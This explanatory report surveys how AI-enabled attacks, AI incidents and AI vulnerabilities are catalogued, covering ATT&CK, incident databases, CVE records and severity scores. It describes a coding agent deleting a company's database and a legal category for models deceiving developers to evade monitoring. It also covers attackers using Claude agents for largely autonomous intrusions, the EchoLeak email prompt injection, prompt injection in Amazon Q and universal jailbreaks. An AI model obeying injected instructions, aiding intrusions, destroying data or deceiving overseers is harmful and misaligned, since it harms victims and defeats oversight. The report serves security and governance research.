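The data come from one company and cover only the accounts it caught. Attackers who ran an open model on their own computers are missing, as are any who avoided detection. Keeping only accounts with detailed activity may also have favored persistent users over people who asked for one piece of malware and left.

An attacker can also divide the work among several companies' models. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes intrusions at Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026, in which the attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Neither company's records alone would likely show the whole operation. The 6.5% figure for lateral movement likewise covers only what people asked Claude to do, and some of the other attackers may have moved through networks by hand or with another model.

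Another problem is that Guru and colleagues designed the score, applied it and then used it to judge what ATT&CK was missing. They did check for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score. The top six actors stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the skill rating alone probably did not produce the results.

The gap between GTG-1002's score and that of a medium-risk actor with 30 techniques could reflect GTG-1002's aims and success as much as its use of an agent. A spy who broke into government systems in several countries by hand would presumably also score highly on threat profile and impact. The paper's explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on one case. Comparing attackers with similar aims and results but different degrees of autonomy would test it better.

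The finding about lateral movement may also be partly circular. The paper describes lateral movement as one of the most heavily weighted activities in its scoring. If that weight counts toward an account's total, accounts that use lateral movement will score higher by design.

The study also has no comparison group from before attackers had these models. It suggests that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but does not measure this. Counting techniques may always have been a poor way to rank attackers.

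The share of accounts in the study at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Better detection may have contributed, according to the study, but the kind of activity changed too. Looking up accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This is some evidence of a real shift, but better detection of activity inside networks would produce the same pattern. Running the later detection system on records from the first six months would help to separate the two explanations.

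That comparison may get harder because Anthropic has since updated its automated detection to catch the behavior associated with high scores. Next year's data will probably contain more of that behavior even if attackers act the same way.

Most of these objections do not undermine the argument about vocabulary, because it does not depend on the score or the rise in risk. One well-documented intrusion is enough to show that a list of techniques can omit who or what was making the decisions. This omission matters in practice because an agent can work on many targets at once without a skilled person for each.

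Other research fits this reading. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already faced. If so, ATT&CK's techniques should still describe the individual steps well, but a list of techniques leaves out the speed and scale of an attack.

### What ATT&CK has added on AI

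ATT&CK already had an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools (T1588.007), which treats a model as a resource to acquire before an attack, like a password cracker. Hermes Codex's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Analysis* describes techniques and campaigns, new in the April 2026 version, that document attackers using AI in live operations. Like the earlier entry, two of the new techniques each cover one use of a model at one stage of an attack. Query Public AI Services (T1682) belongs to Reconnaissance, and Generate Content (T1683) belongs to Resource Development. MITRE applied T1683 to the documentation that Claude wrote during the GTG-1002 campaign.

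In June, Guru and colleagues called for "cross-cutting categories" to identify autonomous behavior that links several techniques, and Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE. Version 20 came out in October. Its additions include Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both in the Execution column, as Rees shows in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*. Direct Prompt Injection might now cover part of how GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards. MITRE had previously recorded those methods only in its summary.

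None of the new techniques Rees marks in the eight columns from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment describes an agent choosing and linking the steps of an attack. Version 20 also has the same 15 tactics and the same kinds of record as version 19, so MITRE has not created a kind of entry for behavior that spans a whole operation.

### Where a record of autonomy could go

The simplest change would be to make autonomous orchestration a technique. It would get a number, and MITRE could link it to defenses and ways to detect it. ATLAS has a partial precedent in Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102), which PromptRiskDB's *Generate Malicious Commands* describes as using a language model to turn plain language into commands during an attack. But MITRE groups techniques by the attacker's immediate goal, and orchestration serves nearly all of them. MITRE could list it under many goals, as it already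 lists Valid Accounts under four, but then readers would learn little about it from where it is listed.

A list also records each technique only as present or absent, which doesn't suit autonomy because autonomy comes in degrees. An attacker who approves every command is using an agent very differently from one who returns a day later to collect the results. Recording only that an attacker used an agent would not help much either. About 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code, and risk scores did not differ significantly between Claude Code, the chat interface and direct programming access.

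Autonomy could instead be an attribute of a campaign, which seems a better fit. MITRE already hints at this by calling the GTG-1002 campaign "AI-orchestrated" and the Mexican breach "AI-assisted". A dedicated field could record which stages the model ran, where a person had to give approval and how many targets the agent worked on at once. An estimate like "80 to 90% of the operation" is a start, but the figure depends on whether one counts commands, hours or decisions.

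The difficulty would be getting the evidence. A victim sees scans, logins and missing data, but usually can't tell whether a person or a model chose the steps. The AI company may have a record of this if the attacker used its service. An attacker running a downloaded model leaves no such record, so "unknown" would have to be an acceptable answer, and probably a common one.

The remaining possibility is to record autonomy in the sequence of an attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense maintains Attack Flow, a format for recording such sequences. An analyst draws each action as a box, usually labels it with an ATT&CK technique, and connects it to the actions it made possible. The format can also show conditions, such as whether a stolen password worked, and whether an attacker needed all of several things or only one of them. For GTG-1002, a flow could show that the exploit gave access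 to the network, that credentials from configuration files gave access to more systems, and that a person gave approval before the data left the network.

This restores the order that a plain list loses, but it does not show whether an AI agent chose the steps. A skilled team could have taken the same steps in the same order, and the two diagrams would look identical. Each connection would also need a label showing whether a person, a fixed script or a model chose the next action. Start and end times for each action would help too, because very short gaps between actions suggest automation, although a script can be as fast as a model.

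An agent may also take a different route into each target, so a flow drawn from one victim's records may not describe the next attack well. In GTG-1002's case, the instructions, the connected tools and the points of human approval are most likely to recur. Such a flow would contain almost none of these, but the AI company could compare them across all 30 targets.

Describing an attack by its techniques is still useful to someone defending a single network, because blocking a stolen password or fixing a vulnerable application stops that step whether a person or an AI agent chose it. The case for a new kind of record is stronger for analysts who compare attackers and decide which ones to investigate first.

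## Incidents: what AI incident databases record and what they miss

AI incident databases record harm whether or not anyone intended it, unlike ATT&CK and ATLAS, which catalog what attackers do. They can therefore include cases such as the coding agent that deleted a company's database in 2025. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020 and is now run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Sean McGregor, who founded the database, took the idea from aviation, where investigators study each accident so that airlines don't repeat it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger and uses software to find incidents in the news.

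### What counts as an incident

The AIID defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. Editors record what public sources allege without ruling on whether it is true. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

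In a near harm, something outside the system interrupts a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm. The guide's example is a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, editors usually leave the event out because the safeguard worked. This keeps their workload manageable, but as a result the database can't show how often safeguards succeed.

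The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an issue as a danger that has not yet led to a known harm or near harm. It gives the example of research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool image-recognition software, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. Most ATLAS case studies are demonstrations of this kind, so the AIID would generally class them as issues.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) reserves "incident" for events that have led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It uses "hazard" for dangers that have not yet caused such harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights without hitting anyone as an incident (number 8), but under the OECD's definition it would be a hazard.

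Laws use narrower terms. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" for frontier models. Three of its four categories require harm:

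- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident can qualify without an attacker or any harm, but deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

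*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still lists the treatment of near misses as an unsolved problem. It argues that conflicting definitions cause friction because a definition can determine who has a legal duty to report.

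### One fault, thousands of victims

Suppose an update causes a city's benefits chatbot to wrongly tell 5,000 people that they don't qualify for rent support, and some of them lose their homes. Depending on who is counting, this could be one incident or 5,000.

| Counted under | Likely number of incidents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID rules | One, perhaps a few more | Editors record the episode once and can add entries for victims whose cases are useful to find separately |
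| OECD definition | One | A "series of events" can be one incident |
| OECD monitor | One or several | The software counts groups of news articles about the same event |
| EU AI Act | One or none | The chatbot would have to be a high-risk system, and the error a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| California's SB 53 | None | Nobody died or was injured, and the harm was not catastrophic |

The AIID's rule seems the most sensible for finding causes, since 5,000 entries for one faulty update would make other incidents hard to find. But it makes the total hard to interpret. Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least US$28 million from more than 20,000 people, counts the same as Incident 1825, in which a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone.

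Some harms also have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* notes that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm to the families ended (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The AIID records the scandal as one incident, number 101.

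The AIID also has a "variant" category for repeated failures, meaning separate events with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors can apply it only if they know the system and the cause. Reports of crashes involving the same car model often lack the technical detail needed to tell one failure from another. Incident 711 covers a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

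Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count harm when one model harms many people. Recording the number of faults separately from the number of people harmed would avoid most of this problem, although early reports often don't include the number of people harmed.

### From news story to incident number

The Japanese bus shows how the AIID makes an entry. On November 9, 2026, the bus swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck the wall. The city of Toyooka suspended the service and posted a notice. From there, the editors' guide sets out these steps:

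1. **Report.** A member of the public or an editor submits the notice, with its text, author and date. The AIID calls any such source a report, whether it is a news story, a court filing or a company's own disclosure.
2. **Search.** An editor checks whether the database already has the event. If it does, the notice joins the existing entry, as would a later lawsuit or investigation.
3. **Incident number.** If the event is new and qualifies, the editor creates an entry with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The entry also lists who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which system was involved.
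4. **Classification.** Someone may later label the entry using one or more taxonomies, which are sets of categories for causes or harms.

Many entries stop after the third step. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all records have the basic fields but classifications are inconsistent. The city's notice listed the cause of the bus accident as unknown, so an editor could fill in every basic field correctly and still be unable to explain why the bus hit the wall.

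By mid-November 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. The number of live entries may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates. In March, the database had 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, or about four reports per incident.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, roughly ten times the AIID's 1,828. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor's data come from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. The monitor's labels come with machine-written reasons, and some of the labels are odd. It classed a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years as a hazard, along with Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts. The AIID normally excludes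 forecasts.

One entry's summary of a police warning in Hyderabad describes AI-assisted attacks "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the stated reason for its hazard label is that no harm had occurred. The monitor also gave the AI incident label to a breach of corporate Claude accounts through a flaw in another company's software. The AIID's rules would probably exclude that breach, because the AI does not seem to have caused it. The monitor's larger total is therefore partly due to looser criteria and partly to a wider search.

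### What companies share in private

When a company suffers a cyberattack, it can often share the evidence with others in its industry through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). A victim might share the fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of the server the file contacted, so that other members can block them. *AI incident sharing* describes the information technology industry's ISAC, whose platform lets member companies exchange and analyze threat data automatically, and proposes an equivalent for AI. The VERIS records behind Verizon's breach report also come largely from organizations with access to this kind of evidence, which journalists rarely have.

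MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense launched in October 2024, follows the cybersecurity model. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE shares anonymized data with a group of trusted recipients. This should encourage companies to disclose technical details that they would not give the press. But outsiders can't browse the submissions, so they can't compare them with the AIID or tell how many describe accidents.

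The AIID was meant to be part of a wider network in which companies and governments shared their own records. Its founder writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that this has not happened as he had hoped, and he blames legal liability. Engineers can learn from a candid account of how a product hurt someone, but that person's lawyers can also use it against the company. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

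McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, because they already have ways to collect security data and face less political resistance. This is probably the quickest way to get something working. But official data would cover attacks first and might not cover accidents for years, and the older security catalogs are already least useful for accidents. McGregor acknowledges that the two fields differ and asks governments to label such data explicitly as security data. He also points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define both kinds of incident and seek to establish a path to federal reporting.

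### Classifying one incident by cause and by harm

In incident 72, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post saying "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Pittaras and McGregor use this case to demonstrate their Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*.

GMF records what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. Here the goal was translation, and the method was a neural network that learned from patterns in text. The suggested causes were too little training data and a bias in the data's distribution, which roughly means that some kinds of Arabic were poorly represented. Annotators inferred these labels from the news reports, similar past incidents and general technical knowledge. The reports said only that Facebook had moved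 to neural translation and that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate.

Outsiders often have to infer what caused an incident, so annotators mark each GMF label "known" or "potential". In roughly the first 12% of the database that experts annotated, about half the labels were "known" and half "potential".

MIT's simpler causal taxonomy classifies harms by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. By those definitions, incident 72 was an unintentional failure by an AI system after deployment. GMF is more useful to engineers, but it covers only technical causes, so it has no category for the decision to arrest someone because of an automatic translation, which was arguably a worse mistake than the mistranslation.

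The other two taxonomies classify incidents by their harm. The one from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, such as many violations of rights. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that might. The arrest happened and affected the man's rights, but people classifying the incident could still disagree over whether time in custody is an observable loss.

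MIT's domain taxonomy has seven broad areas of risk and 24 narrower ones. Incident 72 could go under system failures, because the translation was wrong, or under discrimination, because the software served Arabic speakers worse than others. MIT's tracker requires a single choice, so whether the case is counted as a discrimination incident depends on the classifier's judgment.

A database can use all four taxonomies because they classify different aspects of an incident. A regulator might search for wrongful arrests, while a translation company might search for failures caused by a lack of training data. But Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the taxonomies has been applied to every incident in the AIID. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF classifications, so a search by either taxonomy would have missed most incidents.

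The MIT AI Incident Tracker compensates for the shortage of annotators by using a language model to classify the AIID's incidents. This comes closer to classifying all of them, if the model's labels are reliable.

### How well classifiers agree

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested this on ten incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified each incident separately, then discussed their differences and settled on a final answer. For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, MIT measured agreement with a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Larger disagreements count for more, with a three-grade gap weighted nine times as heavily as a one-grade gap.

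Before their discussion, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU AI Act, which are conventionally considered "fair" and "moderate". A chart showing a rise in severe incidents could therefore look quite different with another pair of raters.

MIT then compared eight language models with the reviewers' final answers. Several matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, causes and broad areas of risk. Four of the eight did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level on all five sets of categories.

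This is encouraging, but it is a low standard. The comparison may also favor the models, because MIT compared their answers with those two people had agreed on after discussion, but compared each reviewer's answers with another person's first attempt. MIT also tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. On the measures with one rating per incident, changing one answer shifts the rate of exact agreement by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

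### What the counts can support

The number of entries depends partly on how hard editors look for incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026, when he searched Balkan and other southeastern European news for cases the database had missed. His next roundup counts 148 from May to July, and the numbering rose by another 210 by mid-November. Because new entries often describe older events, we can't tell from these figures whether harm increased over the year, though it may well have.

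News coverage also shapes what editors can find. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to overrepresent wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and stories in English. Harm inside private organizations or in routine administration is more likely to go unrecorded. A company can have many entries simply because it sells many products.

Even with a complete list of incidents, estimating the risk of using AI requires a measure of how much people use it. Aviation measures use in passenger miles, and according to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Most AI products have no comparable public measure of use. If chatbot incidents doubled in a year while chatbot use tripled, the database would show twice as many incidents even though the number of incidents per use had fallen by a third.

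The OECD monitor can show incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has declined. This measure corrects for the growing attention to AI but not for its growing use. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* likewise tracks the share of coverage given to each of 14 themes, so it is better evidence about the media than about how often harm occurs.

The database's builders accept much of this. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates, and describe the AIID as a map of documented events instead of a census. McGregor argues for the database on the grounds that companies keep repeating mistakes because they have no shared memory of them. One well-documented case can be enough to help prevent a repeat. A team building translation software can look up incident 72 and find two related incidents, gender bias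 in Google Translate and a Chinese app that translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. The team can then test for all three problems without knowing how common they are.

This answers the complaint about rates well, but learning from a failure usually requires knowing its cause. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that neither the AIID nor the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, had a basic field for the cause or severity of an incident. GMF adds some of this information to the AIID, but only for incidents that someone has annotated. Paeth and colleagues add that even the developer cannot recover some causes, because nobody kept the necessary logs.

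The builders also sometimes make a stronger claim. McGregor calls the AIID "the world's standard measure of AI harms", which suggests that it is more than a collection of lessons. He has also argued for proper statistics. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports his view that, unless governments collect good safety data, even the most responsible companies will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one. The AIID can't supply those statistics, but it can show that a type of failure has happened at least once and give investigators a reason to look for more cases.

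### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reporting could provide details that press reports usually lack, since developers have the logs and know which model version was running. The European Commission's draft template, for example, includes fields for the product's software version, what went wrong and the likely cause. The definitive cause goes in a final report.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 | What the public will see |
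|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 | A yearly anonymized summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Annual reports from a state office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Largely waiting on delayed rules for high-risk systems | No general duty to publish reports |

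The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York deadline and starting date. The final law adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, which can cover a warning sign, such as a model deceiving its developer, before anyone is hurt. An earlier version would have tied reporting to critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

Article 73 of the EU law applies to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the rules for these systems until at least December 2027, so few companies are likely to be reporting under it yet. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

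These laws will cover only a small part of what the AIID records. The state laws apply to large developers of frontier models, so neither would normally require a report about the Taiwanese romance scam or the Japanese bus. Developers also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

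The best technical evidence will also mostly stay with the authorities. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, and its yearly summary will combine cases and remove identifying details. The summary may help show whether certain kinds of failure are becoming more common among the companies covered. The public will still have to learn what happened in a particular case from journalists, court records and whatever the company chooses to publish.

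## Vulnerabilities: reporting and disclosing flaws in AI models and products

Researchers often find flaws before they hurt anyone, and vendors need to hear about them before attackers do. For ordinary software, the security industry relies on CVE numbers and an established process for reporting flaws privately. Both work well for products built around AI models, such as office assistants and coding tools. They work much less well for the models themselves, and they were not designed for biased or false output.

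### What a CVE record assumes

A CVE number lets people be confident that they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, organizations called CNAs assign the numbers and publish the records. Many CNAs are software companies that number the flaws in their own products.

A typical record is based on the assumptions that the product has a name, only some versions have the flaw, a vendor is responsible, and a fix exists or is coming. A flaw in an abandoned program can still get a number without a fix, but most people consult the records to find out what to install. The MOVEit flaw met all four assumptions. Progress Software made the program, listed the affected versions and released corrected ones.

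The CVE program also counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if exploiting it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same three attributes that VERIS uses for incidents.

### EchoLeak, from private report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, gives it time to make a fix, and publishes afterwards. EchoLeak, the flaw that let a single email extract a company's data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through the usual steps:

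1. **Private report.** Aim Security's researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.
2. **Triage.** The vendor checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. Microsoft classified this one as critical.
3. **Reserving a number.** Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on April 9. A reserved number tells the public nothing about the flaw, but gives the two sides a common label.
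4. **Fix.** Microsoft corrected Copilot on its own servers in May, as Information Security Buzz reported.
5. **Publication.** Microsoft published the record on June 11, about five months after the report. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* adds that customers had nothing to install.

If a flaw affects several vendors, or a vendor doesn't answer, a coordinator can step in. The best known is CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has done this since 1988. It informs the affected vendors, agrees with them on how long to keep the flaw secret while they work on fixes, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out.

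EchoLeak mostly fits the CVE format. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public copy of the record with later additions, lists the product and the vendor, but the version field contains only a hyphen. A tag marks the product as an "exclusively hosted service", meaning it runs only on the vendor's servers. The record is still useful as a public reference, but customers can't use it to learn which version to avoid.

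Other companies might not have published a record at all. OpenAI (2025) generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. Under that policy, a ChatGPT flaw like EchoLeak would probably not get a number, so we could learn little about which of the two companies has safer products by comparing their CVE counts.

### Amazon Q, where users had to act

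The Amazon Q extension fits the format better because it runs on the programmer's own computer. The record for CVE-2025-8217 lists 1.84.0 as the version containing the attacker's destructive prompt and includes instructions to remove it and install 1.85.0.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traced the flaw to an ordinary cause, an access token with inappropriate permissions for GitHub, a site that hosts program code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 4.0 under version 3 of CVSS and 5.1 under version 4. Both scores are medium, presumably because the planted code did not work.

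A prompt injection in the same product was closer to a flaw in the model. In *The Month of AI Bugs*, the security blog Embrace the Red described how a malicious file could make the assistant run commands. AWS responded in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that the attack needed an open chat session and deliberate access to the file, but acknowledged that some commands could run without a person's confirmation. A vendor can add a confirmation step in a particular version, but the model may still treat hostile text as instructions.

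### Where jailbreaks break the assumptions

The same jailbreak wording can work on models from several companies, so a jailbreak may not belong to a single product. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training program MATS, and Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, are particularly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. They cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. In ordinary software, one CVE number can cover many products if they share the faulty code, but models from different companies usually share no component that anyone can identify as the cause.

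The affected version is also hard to state, because a jailbreak may succeed only some of the time, so a model can't always be listed as simply "affected" or "unaffected". Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of success after 50 tries on Astra or 12 on Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence clearly helps.

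Responsibility for a flaw may also be shared. A bank might build a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, write its instructions and give it access to account records. If a customer talks the chatbot into revealing someone else's balance, the developer could have trained the model better, but the bank chose which records the chatbot could read. Anyone can also download an open model and remove its safeguards, and then there may be no vendor who can fix the copies in use.

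Finally, a fix may be partial and temporary. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic then trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Unlike with a typical software patch, the same technique may still work occasionally, and a differently worded one may work more often. Developers also have to test again when they retrain a model, since a jailbreak that failed on the old model may succeed on the new one.

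### Vulnerability, weakness or neither

One response is to attribute the vulnerability to the application instead of the model. NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time through a website that passes on the attacker's queries. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website. By this argument, any CVE belongs to the application that fails to control access to the model, and statistical behaviors such as bias or memorizing training data are not vulnerabilities.

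This works well for EchoLeak, where an office assistant combined private data, untrusted email and a way to send information out. But the comparison is a little unfair to people who build applications. A website's programmer can reliably keep a visitor's text separate from database commands. In AI systems, as Cisco notes, instructions and data are generally not distinct, so the programmer has no equally reliable method. And when someone jailbreaks a developer's own chatbot, the same company makes the application and the model.

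Jailbreaks raise the hard question of whether a model's refusals are a security boundary. Getting weapons instructions from a chatbot endangers people outside the system, but it doesn't expose another user's messages, alter the system or take it offline. CVE's definition of a vulnerability therefore excludes many jailbreaks that could do far more harm than a typical software flaw.

Biased and false outputs fit the definition of a vulnerability even less well. For example, a program that rates the mood of a text gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by a country's name. This can happen without an attack, and no security property fails. The same is true when a chatbot invents a court case.

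| Flaw | Best category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Vulnerability | An outsider could obtain private data from a specific product |
| Amazon Q extension 1.84.0 | Vulnerability | An outsider put unauthorized code into a specific release |
| An application lets hostile text act as instructions to its model | Weakness (CWE-1427) | This is a general type of flaw, found in many products |
| Software acts on a model's output without checking it | Weakness (CWE-1426) | It becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it in a particular product |
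| A jailbreak gets a chatbot to write forbidden text | Usually neither under CVE | Nobody's data or computer is affected |
| Sentiment ratings depend on the country named | Neither | There is no attacker and no security failure |

"Neither" means only that the flaw falls outside the two catalogs. A company that uses the sentiment program to screen customer complaints should care more about the bias than about many of the vulnerabilities on its list.

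### What CVE and CWE have changed

CWE has adapted more visibly than CVE. In 2021, when researchers suggested that machine-learning failures could become CWE entries, CWE had no entry for prompt injection. It now has CWE-1427, which MITRE (2024) credits to a June 2024 submission from the security company Praetorian, with material from two 2023 proposals. CWE's AI working group helped revise the entry. CWE-1426, which covers failure to validate a generative model's output, also dates from 2024.

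Vendors now use the prompt-injection entry, CWE-1427, though not consistently. For example, GCVE lists an August 2026 vulnerability in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, software that lets agents run code, in which a crafted prompt could bypass the user consent step. The flaw had a named product, a range of affected versions and a corrected release, so it fitted CVE as well as an ordinary bug does. However, Microsoft filed EchoLeak, the best-known prompt injection, under CWE-74, a broad category for injection of all kinds. The record had not changed by November 2026, so a search for CWE-1427 would miss it.

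The CVE program's guidance has taken longer. The program set up an AI working group in August 2024, and in January 2025 the group was still clarifying terms and limits for assigning CVE numbers (CVE Program, 2025). The group later drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record its view that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. They also record a request for clearer criteria.

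According to the security company Zafran, an early conclusion of the group was that a prompt injection that only gets past a filter would generally not receive a CVE number, while one that exposes personal data or reaches hidden functions could. This rule would settle many cases, and it is sensible because it depends on what the attacker gains rather than the method used, though it would also leave most jailbreaks without a number.

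Counting the AI flaws already in CVE takes some work. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a group of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on AI itself.

The CVE Program now also has to handle the flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Participants at a July 2026 forum reported sharply higher workloads, and nearly half of them worked on receiving and checking reports (*CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026). The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets AI labs assign CVE numbers to some of the flaws they find for a six-month trial period. A person has to validate each finding, and labs can't number flaws in products whose makers are already CNAs. If the supplier is not a CNA, the lab has to wait 72 hours before publishing so that the supplier can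 choose a different CNA. The pilot may relieve some of the pressure, but it doesn't address whether a jailbreak should get a CVE number.

### Scoring how bad a flaw is

Existing severity scores give odd results for hosted AI products. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 7.5. They disagreed on two of the eight questions behind a CVSS score. Microsoft judged that the attack could reach beyond the faulty component and make minor changes to data, and NVD judged that it could do neither. Changing only NVD's answer about reach would raise its score to 8.6. Reach is hard to judge for an assistant that reads the user's email and files, because those can be seen as part of the product or as separate systems.

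EPSS, another common score, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak about 7%, a higher score than about 94% of vulnerabilities had, although Microsoft had fixed the only servers running the product 18 months earlier. EPSS is useful for old flaws that remain on computers nobody has updated, but EchoLeak could not remain anywhere once those servers were fixed.

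For jailbreaks, Anthropic proposed a separate scale in mid-2026, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for four properties:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
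- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
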